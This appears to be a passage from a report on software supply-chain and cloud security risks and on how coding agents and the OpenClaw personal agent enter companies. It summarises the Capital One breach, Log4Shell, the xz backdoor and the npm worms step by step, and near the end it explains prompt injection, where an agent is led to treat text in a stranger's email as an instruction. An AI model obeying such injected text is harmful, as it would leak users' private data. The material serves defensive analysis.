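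Capital One, a large American bank, had none of the problems of a secret purchase. Its management had chosen AWS publicly and spent years moving the bank's systems there. In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former AWS employee, copied data on about 106 million people in the United States and Canada who held or had applied for its credit cards. She did it in four steps:

1. Capital One ran a firewall, a program that filters web traffic, on a rented AWS server and had configured it wrongly. Thompson could make it send requests for her.
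2. She had it contact the metadata service, an internal address from which programs on an AWS server collect temporary credentials.
3. The reply contained the credentials for the firewall's role, the set of permissions that Capital One had given it.
4. That role could list and read the bank's buckets, so she used the credentials to copy what was in them.

Block Public Access would not have stopped the attacker, because her requests came with valid credentials and would have worked on private buckets. The weak point was that a firewall had permission to read files of credit card applications. The bank may have chosen to allow this, but more likely an engineer overlooked it during setup. A coding agent that inherits a developer's access to a live database raises the same problem.

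Capital One learned of the theft in July, when a stranger emailed to say that its data seemed to be on GitHub. The US banking regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, fined the bank $80 million in 2020 for failing to assess the risks properly before it moved to the cloud. Such lapses in approved services were not unusual. When NASA's auditors tested nine authorized cloud services for their 2017 report, seven had security plans that lacked the recommended controls.

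In November 2019 AWS released a second version of the metadata service. It requires a program to first ask for a token, using a type of request that an attacker usually can't get a misconfigured firewall to send. AWS left the old version working for customers who did nothing. Tafani-Dereeper reports in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* that six years later about half of AWS's virtual servers enforced the new version, and that older servers were less likely to enforce it.

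## Open-source packages chosen by developers

Unlike a rented server, open-source software usually doesn't show up on anyone's card statement, because its license lets anyone use the code free of charge. Developers use it for tasks common to many programs, such as formatting dates or keeping a log. They download it in *packages* from a *registry*, an online collection open to everyone. The largest registry is npm, which belongs to GitHub and serves the programming language JavaScript. It held over 3.5 million packages in July 2025, according to *Detecting and Characterizing Low and No Functionality Packages in the NPM Ecosystem* (2025).

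A developer can install a package with one command, "npm install" followed by the package's name. Finance has no price to approve and lawyers have no contract to negotiate, so installing it doesn't trigger the steps that would alert the company to a purchase. Publishing a package is about as easy. When Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues studied npm for *Small World with High Risks* (2019), anyone with an account could publish, and nobody systematically checked the code.

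### One command, many packages

A *dependency* is a package that another program needs to run. Many dependencies have dependencies of their own, called *transitive dependencies*, and the install command fetches all of them.

Developers who choose ESLint, a popular tool for finding mistakes in code, have probably never heard of is-number, a package that ESLint depends on indirectly. The package checks whether a value is a number. *Towards Sustainable and Secure Reuse in Dependency Supply Chains* (2025) reports that is-number had four contributors and had gone six years without an update, and quotes a user who put its downloads at 69 million a week.

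Zimmermann and colleagues measured how far this goes, using data up to April 2018. Installing an average npm package then meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, the people with the right to publish new versions. The numbers get this large because dependencies multiply. The average package had 1.3 direct dependencies in 2011 and 2.8 in 2018. If every package needs d others, and the chain is four levels deep, one install brings in up to

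d + d² + d³ + d⁴

packages, which is 8 for d = 1.3 and 94 for d = 2.8. Real chains vary in depth and often share packages, so this is only a rough picture. But it explains how developers can choose slightly more packages and end up with many more.

More recently, He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025), in *Pinning Is Futile*, sampled 10,000 popular and active GitHub projects, with data up to September 2023. The median project listed 11 packages for its finished program, which brought in another 150. Counting the tools used to write and test the program, it listed 23, which brought in another 848. Whole projects need more packages than a single package does, so these figures don't mean that dependencies had grown tenfold since 2018. For popular npm packages, the same study found an average of 66 transitive dependencies, slightly fewer than Zimmermann and colleagues had found for npm as a whole.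 Nobody seems to have repeated the count of maintainers, and *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) still quotes the old figures of 79 and 39.

The number of maintainers matters because a malicious package can expose a user's credentials. For years, npm ran any installation script in a package with the permissions of the person installing it, so a stranger's script could read the same keys and login tokens that a coding agent inherits from its user. If each of 39 maintainers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing control of their account in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 4%. Some maintainers also have far more influence than others. In 2018, 20 of them could together reach more than half of npm.

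When a developer chooses to bring ESLint into the company, the maintainers of ESLint and its dependencies decide what else comes with it. They can change that with any new release.

### Searching for Log4j

Log4j is a free package that Java programs use to keep a log of their activity. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, and in 2013 they accepted a contributed feature that let Log4j look up data on other servers. The feature contained a serious flaw, later named Log4Shell, which an attacker could use in three steps:

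1. The attacker sends a program some text that it will probably log, such as a username, and includes the address of a server under the attacker's control.
2. Log4j treats the address as a lookup and contacts the server.
3. The server returns code, and the program runs it.

An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba privately reported the flaw on November 24, 2021. Apache released a fix on December 10, a day after details began to circulate in public. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a US government investigation, reports that many companies could not work out where to apply the fix.

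A commercial supplier could have written to its customers, but Apache didn't have any in that sense, and nobody had a full list of the software that included Log4j. Developers could install the package without a purchase order, which made it convenient but left no record of who had it. They had also built Log4j into thousands of other packages and products, where common scanning tools had difficulty finding it. A company that had bought a product with the flaw had to wait for the vendor to check and issue an update. Apache then published three more releases by December 28 to fix further flaws, so teams that had just finished upgrading had to start again.

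One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours responding to Log4Shell, about a year's work for 16 people. The board did not learn of any significant attacks on critical infrastructure. It found that attackers had generally exploited the flaw less than many experts predicted, but was cautious about this because many organizations did not collect or report such data. Still, the best-documented effect of Log4Shell is the work of finding and replacing vulnerable copies of Log4j.

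The board made 19 recommendations. It told organizations to keep accurate inventories of their systems and applications and to have a written procedure for responding to vulnerabilities. It also said that software makers should supply a list of components with their products, and that companies that build commercial software on open-source packages should help pay for the developers and security engineers those projects need. This funding would have been the most likely to prevent Log4Shell, while an inventory would only have shortened the search for affected systems. The board thought that a suitably experienced reviewer could have spotted the problem in 2013, but the volunteers didn't have the resources for such a review.

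The board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to stay in use for a decade or more, and downloads so far fit that prediction. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* reports that developers downloaded Log4j nearly 300 million times in 2025, and that about 13% of those downloads, or 40 million, still had the flaw. The share was 40% in 2022, according to SC Media's *vulnerable instances of log4j still being used nearly 3 years later*. Sonatype runs Maven Central, the main Java registry, so it can count downloads directly, though it also sells tools for avoiding vulnerable packages.

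Forty million downloads may come from far fewer programs, because one neglected project can download the same vulnerable version thousands of times. Sonatype's Brian Fox told Cloud Wars that nearly all vulnerable downloads come from automated builds, which fetch whatever version is listed in the project's configuration file. But a person has to update that file, and many people still hadn't done so four years after the fix.

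### What a package's owner can do

Log4j's maintainers made an honest mistake. Other cases show how much a company depends on whoever controls a package, even when the code has no flaw.

In March 2016 the developer of left-pad, a tiny package that adds characters to the left of a piece of text, removed it from the npm registry. A large share of npm's packages depended on it directly or indirectly, and developers could not install them. The registry restored left-pad within hours and then limited authors' freedom to withdraw packages that others use. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the growth in dependencies temporarily paused around that time, even when they excluded the developer's other packages. Developers may have become more careful during the pause.

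In 2024, an attacker put a backdoor in xz, a compression tool included in most versions of the Linux operating system. The attacker had contributed useful work for about two years, earned a maintainer's trust, and become a co-maintainer. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes the attack as targeted social engineering of maintainers, followed by small changes to build scripts that inserted hidden code. The backdoor targeted ssh, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. An engineer noticed that his logins had become slow and found the backdoor before most systems received it. A company that had carefully reviewed xz when it first adopted the tool would not have found anything wrong.

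In September 2025 an attack on npm spread without anyone having to win over each maintainer. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) explains how the worm, known as Shai-Hulud, worked:

1. A developer's computer ran malware from an infected package, which searched it for login tokens and cloud keys.
2. The malware sent these to the attacker and posted them in a public GitHub repository.
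3. It logged in to npm as the developer, added itself to the developer's other packages and published new versions.
4. Anyone who installed those versions could become the next source of infection.

The worm infected more than 500 packages. GitHub removed them and blocked uploads containing the known malware. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* says the worm could otherwise have enabled "an endless stream of attacks". GitHub is describing its own success, but no individual company could have removed the packages for everyone.

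### Checks before installation

Some large companies have an open-source program office, a team that sets rules on which licenses and packages developers may use. If the company also makes developers download from an internal registry that carries only approved packages, it can keep unwanted packages out. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz recommended lists of approved packages after a later worm.

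It's hard to judge from outside how much these offices prevent, but they can't read all the code. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that checking the changes in one new release of each of the 400 most popular packages would mean reading over 100,000 lines. A company that approved packages by name, without reading the code, would have approved xz despite its backdoor.

A registry can protect all its users, including those whose employer has no such office. After Shai-Hulud, GitHub announced that developers publishing from their own computers would have to use two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. It also said that publishing tokens would expire after seven days. GitHub encouraged *trusted publishing* too, which lets an automated build system prove its identity to npm without a long-lived token that someone could steal.

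GitHub added more protections to npm in 2026. If someone changes the email address of a high-impact account or uses a recovery code, the account can't publish for 72 hours, which gives the real owner time to react. Maintainers can also opt in to *staged publishing*, where a person must approve each release before it goes out. In June, GitHub announced that npm version 12 would turn off installation scripts by default, though developers can approve the ones they need. Like AWS's lock on storage buckets, this default can protect people who have never heard of the setting.

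These measures make stolen tokens less useful, but they haven't stopped the worms. In August 2026 attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a popular package for storing data, and started the ChainDrop worm. They put malicious files into the project's main code and immediately made a new release. npm accepted it with valid *provenance*, a signed record of where and how a package was built. The record was accurate because the release had come from the project's own build system, but users could not learn from it that the maintainer hadn't written the code. Muncaster reported more than 430 infected packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gave a much higher count on the same day. Staged publishing might have stopped the first release if the project had turned it on and the attackers could not also give the second approval.

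npm also scans every new version for malware. Developers publish over 30,000 packages a day and hundreds of them are malicious, according to GitHub, which has a person confirm each detection before acting. It does so because even a 1% rate of false alarms would block hundreds of legitimate packages daily.

Some malware still gets through. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that four new releases that September contained a worm payload researchers had already documented. A month later, *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) described a campaign that had published eight malicious packages since August 2023. These reports cover only failures, so they don't show what share of malware the scanner catches. Registries of add-on "skills" for AI agents have had similar problems.

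### Updates and inventories

Updating a package soon after a new release brings in security fixes quickly, but can also bring in malware. By default, npm records a range of acceptable versions when a developer adds a package. The entry "^1.2.0", for example, accepts any version from 1.2.0 up to but not including 2.0.0. The next installation may therefore fetch a release that nobody at the company has looked at.

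A developer can instead *pin* a package to one exact version. He and colleagues tested this by simulating a year of installations for 20,000 packages and projects, with and without pins on every direct dependency. Pinning reduced the median number of links through which a new release could arrive automatically from 65 to only 60, because transitive dependencies kept their own version ranges. In projects with 498 or more dependencies, it increased exposure to malicious updates, probably because pins cause version conflicts, which npm resolves by installing extra copies of packages. Pinning also raised the average number of packages with known vulnerabilities from 2.1 to 2.7.

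The simulation assumes that nobody updates the pins by hand, so a team that updates them diligently would do better on vulnerabilities. An application can also use a *lock file*, which fixes the version of every package it uses, including transitive ones, until someone regenerates the file. A package's developers cannot pass their lock file on to its users. Tools for AI agents have a more basic problem. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports that a registry of servers that supply such tools does not keep versions of the tools' definitions.

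Automated update tools check for new releases so that developers don't have to. GitHub's Dependabot proposes each update, and a developer accepts or rejects it. Since July 2026, Dependabot has waited until a release is at least three days old before proposing it, except for security fixes, which it still proposes immediately. The delay is useful only if someone else examines the release in the meantime, which scanners and security companies now do routinely.

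Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* found that organizations often leave packages out of date and also adopt new releases as soon as they appear. Of the organizations it studied, 87% were running software with at least one known exploitable vulnerability. More warnings may not help much, since developers surveyed for *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development* (2026) complained that security tools already produced too many.

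A *software bill of materials* (SBOM), the list of components that the Log4j board wanted vendors to supply, shows which programs contain a package once somebody discovers a problem with it. It does not keep bad packages out. The board spoke to groups representing organizations that already used SBOMs, and none reported having found Log4j with one. The lists described components inconsistently, lacked version information, and were difficult to process automatically. This was an early test of an immature tool, but it is the most direct evidence available of how SBOMs performed in a real emergency.

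The EU has since passed the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers must keep an SBOM and, from September 2026, report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Both duties help once a vulnerable component is already in a product. The Act also requires manufacturers to take care when choosing third-party components, which could keep some bad packages out. But under the timetable adopted in 2024, that duty and the SBOM requirement apply only from December 2027, so nobody can yet measure their effect. The duties fall on the company that sells the product, not on volunteers who give packages away. The Act generally doesn't apply when a developer installs a package for a program that only colleagues will use, so the employer must decide whether to keep an SBOM.

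## Coding agents in companies: who brought them in

Coding agents often leave traces in the code they work on, so researchers can count the projects that use them without asking anyone. Robbes and colleagues estimate that 22.20% to 28.66% of the 128,018 public GitHub projects they examined had adopted agents by February 21, 2026. Hardly any projects had adopted one in 2024. Adoption sped up when Anthropic released Claude Code in late February 2025, and again that May, when several competitors appeared. It slowed in the autumn, then picked up sharply at the start of 2026.

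These figures show how fast agents spread, but not who decided to use them. In a company, that could be a developer who told nobody, a team that asked for permission, or a chief executive who ordered everyone to use them.

### Looking for traces in public code

Robbes and colleagues wanted projects with real programming activity. A project needed at least 10 stars, which are bookmarks from other GitHub users, plus 5,000 lines of code and 100 *commits*, or saved sets of changes. It also needed a commit from the past three months, and copies of other projects didn't count. The researchers then searched for several kinds of trace:

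- Agents read instructions and settings from files with fixed names, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code.
- A project's ignore list names files that should stay on a developer's own computer. If CLAUDE.md is on the list, somebody probably has one.
- Claude Code signs commits as a co-author unless the user turns this off.
- Codex puts its work on a *branch*, a separate line of development, with a name that starts with "codex/". Some *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that others can review before they join the main code, also carry a label with the agent's name.

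They wrote nearly 200 such rules, covering 63 agents. To test the rules, two researchers checked about 400 each of the flagged files, commits and pull requests. They found eight clear mistakes among the commits, one among the pull requests and none among the files, though a few percent were borderline.

The lower estimate of 22.20% counts only projects with a visible trace. There were 15,467 with traces in their files or ignore list, and another 12,951 with traces only in their commits or pull requests. The upper estimate tries to include projects that show neither. Among the 15,467 projects with file traces, only 61.03% also had a commit trace, so a search of commits misses about four in ten of them. If it misses the same proportion of agent users among projects without file traces, the real number there is not 12,951 but

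12,951 ÷ 0.6103 ≈ 21,220,

which brings the total to 36,687 projects, or 28.66%.

The assumption could be wrong in either direction. Some projects may have a CLAUDE.md file only because someone briefly tried an agent, in which case the search misses fewer real users than it seems to. But people who keep instruction files out of a project may also be the ones who turn signatures off, in which case it misses more. The researchers call the upper figure a very rough approximation, though they think their methods undercount overall, partly because they checked 500 projects where the share of agent-signed commits had dropped to zero. In half of them, developers had since added or edited an agent's instruction or settings files, which suggests they hadn't given up on agents.

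A project counts here as having adopted agents if it shows at least one trace of them, which is a low threshold. Among the projects with agent files, about a third had no visible agent commits, and in 19% agents had contributed to more than a fifth of all commits since adoption.

### Newer projects and hidden use

In June 2026 the same team published a follow-up, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026). It covers 12,794 projects created after August 29, 2025, and compares them with a new search of the older sample from early April.

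| | Older projects | Newer projects |
|---|---|---|
| Traces in files or ignore list | 14.70% | 60.03% |
| Lower estimate of adoption | 26.46% | 71.83% |
| Upper estimate of adoption | 32.89% | 76.15% |
| Agents in over a fifth of commits (projects with agent files) | 21.1% | 41.2% |

Even among the older projects, the lower estimate had risen by more than four percentage points in about six weeks.

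The newer sample probably exaggerates how common agents are in new projects generally. A project had at most seven months or so to reach 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, which is much easier with an agent. Suppose an agent makes a project three times as likely to get that far. If 46% of all new projects used one, their share of the sample would be

(3 × 0.46) ÷ (3 × 0.46 + 0.54) ≈ 72%,

which is about what the researchers found. The factor of three is only an illustration, but Robbes and colleagues also raise the possibility that their thresholds favor agent users. Many of the newer projects are also tools for coding agents or add-ons to them, and their developers were always likely to use agents themselves.

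Hidden use has the opposite effect. A developer can turn off Claude Code's signature with one setting, or let the agent write the code and then commit it by hand. Some agents don't sign commits at all. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GitHub search in October 2025 found 2.1 million matches for Codex's branch names but only 305 for commits signed with its email address.

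Commit sizes give some idea of how much agent use stays hidden. In the older projects, the median commit added 10 lines without an agent's signature and 30 with one. In the newer projects, these figures were 29 and 42. New projects involve writing more code from scratch, but that should affect both kinds of commit. The median signed commit grew by 40%, while the median unsigned commit nearly tripled in size. Robbes and colleagues find it implausible that people suddenly wrote that much more, and think many of the unsigned commits came from agents.

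### Why public code can't show approval

Even a perfect count of agents on GitHub would not show whether an employer had approved them. Many public projects belong to volunteers who have no employer to approve their tools. In the newer sample, a single developer had created more projects with agent traces than Microsoft had. If a company's project contains a CLAUDE.md file, the other developers can see that someone uses Claude Code, but the security team may never look there. A settings file may also list the actions an agent can take without asking, as Robbes and colleagues point out, but it won't show whether anyone other than the developer agreed to that list.

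The timing of adoption is weak evidence of who brought agents in. In the first study, traces appeared almost overnight across the projects of ioBroker, an open-source home-automation platform, and all 48 projects now have agent files. This suggests a single decision for all of them. At Google and the Apache Software Foundation, traces increased steadily, which suggests that teams decided one by one. But a company can also approve an agent on a single day and let teams adopt it when they like, and outsiders would see the same steady increase.

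Adoption also varied a lot between organizations. Across the 20 with the most projects in the sample, 17% of projects had traces of coding agents in their files or ignore lists, compared with 12% overall. The share was 26% at Microsoft, which sells its own coding agent, and 2% at the infrastructure software company HashiCorp. Robbes and colleagues suspect that use is higher still in companies' private code, because employers often pay for subscriptions that volunteers would have to buy themselves.

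### Surveys of unapproved use

Surveys can include direct questions about approval. News reports and vendors often draw on surveys from Harness, Sonar and Black Duck. All three companies sell software for testing, checking or releasing code, so they benefit if customers worry about ungoverned AI. The surveys' headline figures also measure different things.

Harness (2025) surveyed 500 engineering leaders and developers and reported in January that "only 48% of developers use IT-approved AI tools". ITPro's *Shadow AI is creeping its way into software development* reported that 52% of developers don't use approved tools, and its headline said that more than half admitted to using unauthorized ones. The headline doesn't follow from the figure, because the 52% could include people who used no AI tools at all. Harness' *Software Development Productivity Crisis Costing Companies Millions* gives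 the same 48% as the share who use "approved development tools", with no mention of AI. At most, the survey shows that about half of the developers used an approved tool around the end of 2024, not that the other half broke a rule.

Another Harness figure changed in a similar way when ITPro reported it. Harness announced that 60% of organizations lacked a formal process for finding errors and vulnerabilities in AI-generated code. ITPro reported that three-fifths of engineering leaders said companies need policies that set out such a process, which a leader could easily say even if their own company already had one.

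Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) uses a clearer question. In October 2025, Sonar asked developers which kind of account they had used for each AI tool for work in the past year, personal or "work-sanctioned". All 1,149 respondents, who came from around the world, had used AI in their jobs during that year. Sonar's press release (2026) summarized the result as 35% of developers accessing AI coding tools through personal accounts.

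But the 35% seems to describe tools rather than developers. It matches the plain average of the personal-account shares for the ten tools in Sonar's chart, which run from 63% for the search service Perplexity down to 17% for GitHub Copilot and Amazon Q:

(63 + 52 + 40 + 36 + 35 + 33 + 28 + 27 + 17 + 17) ÷ 10 = 34.8.

The share of developers who used a personal account for at least one tool is probably higher. Sonar reports that 74% of developers had used ChatGPT and that 52% of those used a personal account, which is already 38% of all developers. If a developer uses four tools, each with an independent 35% chance of being on a personal account, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.65⁴, or 82%. The choices are surely not independent, since an employer that pays for one tool may well pay for the others, so the real figure should be between 38% and 82%.

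A personal account also doesn't prove unapproved use. Some employers allow personal accounts, and Sonar's sample included self-employed developers, who don't need an employer's approval. ChatGPT and Perplexity raise the average, and many people use them to look things up rather than change code. The shares were mostly lower for products that include coding agents: 36% for Claude and Claude Code together, 35% for Codex, 27% for the AI code editor Cursor and 17% for Copilot. Sonar thinks the low figures for Copilot and Amazon Q suggest "a more formal, top-down rollout", meaning that management chose them.

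Other knowledge workers seem to do this too. ITPro also cites a survey by the software company Software AG, in which 75% of knowledge workers used AI and more than half of those used tools their employer hadn't issued.

### Surveys of missing policy

Black Duck's *The State of AI-Powered Software Development* reports a research firm's March 2026 survey of 831 people, all at organizations with at least 500 employees and most of them in technology. Respondents chose the description that best fitted their organization's approach to AI coding assistants. Thirty percent chose "fully governed", which meant that the organization formally approves the tools, manages them centrally and actively monitors their use. Another 44% said their organization had approval policies but limited monitoring. The remaining quarter said their organization had only informal guidelines or left the choice to individual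 developers.

Nearly three-quarters of these organizations had a policy for approving AI tools, though Black Duck emphasizes that fewer than a third were fully governed. The large gap was in monitoring. Some organizations that called themselves fully governed still relied on developers to note by hand, in each pull request, whether AI had written the code.

More than half of the respondents were executives or other senior leaders, and only 13% were technical contributors such as developers. Among top executives, 74% thought AI assistants had greatly improved productivity and release speed, compared with 38% of technical contributors. Nearly half of the executives rated AI-generated code as excellent, but only 8% of the contributors did. If executives also rate their organizations' rules too generously, the true share of fully governed organizations is below 30%.

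The same problem affects Black Duck's main argument, that governance makes AI more productive. Among respondents at fully governed organizations, 90% reported a major improvement, compared with 44% of the others. Good rules may help, for example by settling in advance which code needs a security test. But optimistic executives would tend to report both full governance and a major improvement, and this senior sample includes many executives.

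The survey can't show how common bans are. Almost everyone (97%) said they actively used AI assistants, and only 1% said their organization didn't allow them. But the 1% answer was only for people who didn't use AI, so anyone who ignored a ban would be among the 97%.

The surveys are compatible despite their different numbers. Harness counted developers with an approved tool, Sonar asked about accounts, and Black Duck asked mostly senior people to judge their organizations, more than a year after Harness published its figure. A developer can work at a company with an approval policy, use Copilot through the company and still paste an error message into a personal ChatGPT account. The surveys suggest that this mixture is common, and that more large companies have rules for AI than check whether anyone follows them.

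### Orders from above

In some companies, management pushed harder for adoption than staff did, although the term *bottom-up* suggests that staff wanted agents first and management caught up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives two public examples. The e-commerce company Shopify made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools.

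Their own study follows a mid-sized customer-support software company with several hundred engineers, which the researchers agreed not to name. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of doubling their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests (changes accepted into the company's code) per engineer per month. The researchers obtained records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of who had used AI tools and how much.

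The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The target counted only merged pull requests, and the increase in those was slightly larger.

To find out how much of this came from AI, the researchers couldn't just compare users with non-users, because the early users had been far more productive to begin with. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same in those months. In their preferred model,

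log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + company-wide level that month + 0.11 × (1 if using AI) + 0.025 × log(1 + AI-written lines so far).

The 0.11 represents an immediate increase of about 12% when a developer starts using AI, since e^0.11 ≈ 1.12. The last term grows as the developer uses AI more. By April 2026 the two AI terms totaled 0.38, which corresponds to an increase by a factor of e^0.38 ≈ 1.46. The rest of the doubling occurred among users and non-users in the same months, and AI may or may not have caused it. For instance, better models or automated reviewers could have helped everyone at once.

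The size of the gain is uncertain, because two other methods found a smaller effect of adoption, which in one of them was not statistically significant. Over the first nine months after adoption, the heaviest users produced about three times as much as they had just before they started, while light users gained nothing. This difference may arise because people with a lot to ship use AI more.

He and colleagues found little sign that developers split changes into several pull requests to meet the public target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes per developer at least doubled. Developers also worked about one more day a month, but that explains at most a fifth of the gain.

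### Did the order bring the agents in?

Output barely rose when the order went out. Most of the developers who took up AI started in the months after the email, when the company introduced Claude Code. The order may have prompted them to start, and the researchers treat it as the catalyst for adoption. They don't estimate its separate effect, because everyone received it at the same time and there was no comparison group. The study therefore can't support the conclusion that the order did little and that developers made the change themselves.

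A few enthusiasts at this company had started using Cursor well before June 2025. The company provided AI tools without limits on seats or use and encouraged people to experiment. These early users resemble the APL programmers at APEX in 1981, who also built things on a service their employer had already supplied. An executive at the company then made AI use an expectation. Only 36 developers in the sample were still working without AI after a new Claude model came out in February 2026. Average spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

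It is less clear why executives give such orders. The gap in Black Duck's survey may be part of the reason, because people who think AI has transformed their company will want more of it. Interviews suggest that pressure alone can backfire. Earlier research describes a "productivity pressure paradox", in which managers raise expectations but don't give staff time to learn the tools, and so lose the gains they wanted.

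### What happened to code review

The clearest downside at the company was in code review, where a colleague reads a change before it joins the main code. Pull requests increased to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while reviewers increased to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

The company coped mostly by giving code review to AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also commented less often. The share of pull requests on which they left a written comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half. Towards the end of the study, the company began approving some changes automatically.

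So far this does not seem to have caused a large increase in bad code. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and they were not noticeably more likely to fix bugs soon after an AI-written change than to add features. But these coarse measures miss defects that nobody has noticed yet and code that works today but will be hard to maintain. The researchers conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

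Code review is also different from the security review that a company like GitLab requires before anyone uses a new tool. A security team might spend weeks vetting an agent's supplier before approving it, and a year later a third of what the agent and its users produce may go unread. Code review checks the agent's work after approval, and it can weaken without anyone deciding that it should. The target at this company counted merged pull requests, so it measured the extra output but not the decline in review.

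We can't tell from one company how common this is. It had generous budgets and many new projects, where the gains from AI were largest, so He et al. regard their results as an upper bound rather than an average. Still, most companies would find it hard to triple their code changes without hiring reviewers or reading less of the code.

### Three routes into a company

The evidence fits three routes by which agents enter companies, and *bottom-up* describes only some of them.

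Unapproved use is the shadow AI that security agencies warn about. A developer starts without asking, usually on a personal account that the employer doesn't control and can't close when the developer leaves. Sonar's figures suggest that about a third of people who use Claude or Codex do so on personal accounts, though some of them have permission.

Developers can also get an agent approved by pressing for it. They try it at home or in secret, tell their managers how much time it saves, and keep asking until the company buys licenses. Adoption is still bottom-up, but the company has a chance to review the agent before most people use it. Organizations did something similar with some of the older shadow systems, moving them to the computing department once they found them. This kind of adoption is hard to measure because the developers end up with ordinary company accounts. In a survey like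 Sonar's, a license that developers spent months requesting looks the same as one that an executive provided without being asked.

When executives order developers to use an agent, the developers aren't going around the rules, but the order can still leave too little time for a security review. If several hundred engineers have twelve months to double their output, a security team that wants three months to assess the agent is holding them up, and it has to ask for that time from the executive who set the deadline. The agent may then be formally approved with little more scrutiny than one that a developer installed alone.

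A company can go through all of these routes, starting with a few personal accounts, then buying licenses, then setting a target. No route by itself determines what the agent can access or which actions it takes without asking. Claude Code inherits a developer's access to the live database whether the developer installs it on the chief technology officer's orders or in secret. The route mainly affects who can fix this. An employer that ordered the rollout knows which agents it has and can set their permissions centrally, if somebody takes the time.

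Nobody has a good estimate of how common each route is. A survey could ask developers which came first: their own use, the company's approval or an instruction to start. Company records are a poor substitute because they usually begin when the company starts paying. The detailed logs of the 802 developers cover only accounts that the company provided. A developer who had already used an agent for months on a personal account would appear in them as a beginner, and the jump in output at "adoption" would look smaller than it was.

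## OpenClaw: a personal agent that employers and governments tried to restrict

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the first version in November 2025. By February 2026 some employers had told staff to keep it off work computers, and in March Chinese authorities restricted it at government agencies and state-owned companies. Employers worried about OpenClaw because it connected to so much and nobody had vetted it. The suspicion did not extend to agents in general, since other executives were pressing their engineers to use coding agents in the same months.

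### How it works

A coding agent mostly works in a project folder while a developer is at the keyboard. OpenClaw runs all the time, including when its user is out. Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, gives the example of a user whose brother has sent a message asking which iPad the user bought for their father. The user asks OpenClaw to find out and reply. Based on the design that Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026) set out in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, the request goes through these steps:

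1. The *gateway*, a program that runs continuously on the user's computer or a rented server, checks who sent the request and passes it on.
2. OpenClaw sends it to an outside supplier's model, along with relevant notes from earlier conversations.
3. The model replies with tool calls, first to read the brother's message and then to search the user's email for the receipt.
4. OpenClaw carries these out and returns the results to the model.
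5. The model asks for a reply to the brother, and OpenClaw sends it.

For this errand the agent needs private data, someone else's text, and a way to send messages. One researcher has called that combination a "lethal trifecta" because the model may treat text in a stranger's email as an instruction, which is called *prompt injection*. If the agent lacks any of the three, an attacker can't steal data this way, but the agent can't answer the brother either.

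OpenClaw can use a computer's files, command line and web browser. Its license lets anyone copy and change it, so there is no vendor to fill in a security questionnaire. It works with models from several suppliers, so it can keep running if one of them cuts it off.

### The surge of January 2026

Steinberger first called the program Warelay and had renamed it Clawdbot by early January. He changed the name to Moltbot on January 27, after a trademark complaint from Anthropic, and to OpenClaw three days later. Its popularity surged that week, and *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it gained 60,000 GitHub stars in four days. On March 3 it passed React, a package that many websites use, to become the most-starred software project on GitHub, with 250,829 stars. A star takes one click and doesn't show that anyone installed the program.

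Li and colleagues say OpenClaw became popular partly because people who couldn't program could install it and talk to it in a familiar app. One of the project's maintainers warned that it was far too dangerous for anyone who didn't understand the command line.

On February 14, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after OpenClaw. The project had quickly opened to outside contributors but, according to Li and colleagues, had no steering committee or security response team.

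Much of the security review happened after people had installed OpenClaw. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 security advisories between January 31 and April 15, or more than six a day. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit, and 150 more arrived in the second half of February while developers were still merging fixes for the first batch. The total partly reflects how many researchers were looking, so it doesn't show that OpenClaw's code was worse than a less famous program's.

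### What employers did

On January 26, Jason Grad, chief executive of the internet proxy provider Massive, told his 20 employees to keep the agent off all company hardware and "away from work-linked accounts", according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*. None of them had installed it yet, which makes this a rare case of governance coming before use. It probably helped that the company is small enough for its chief executive to set a rule in one message.

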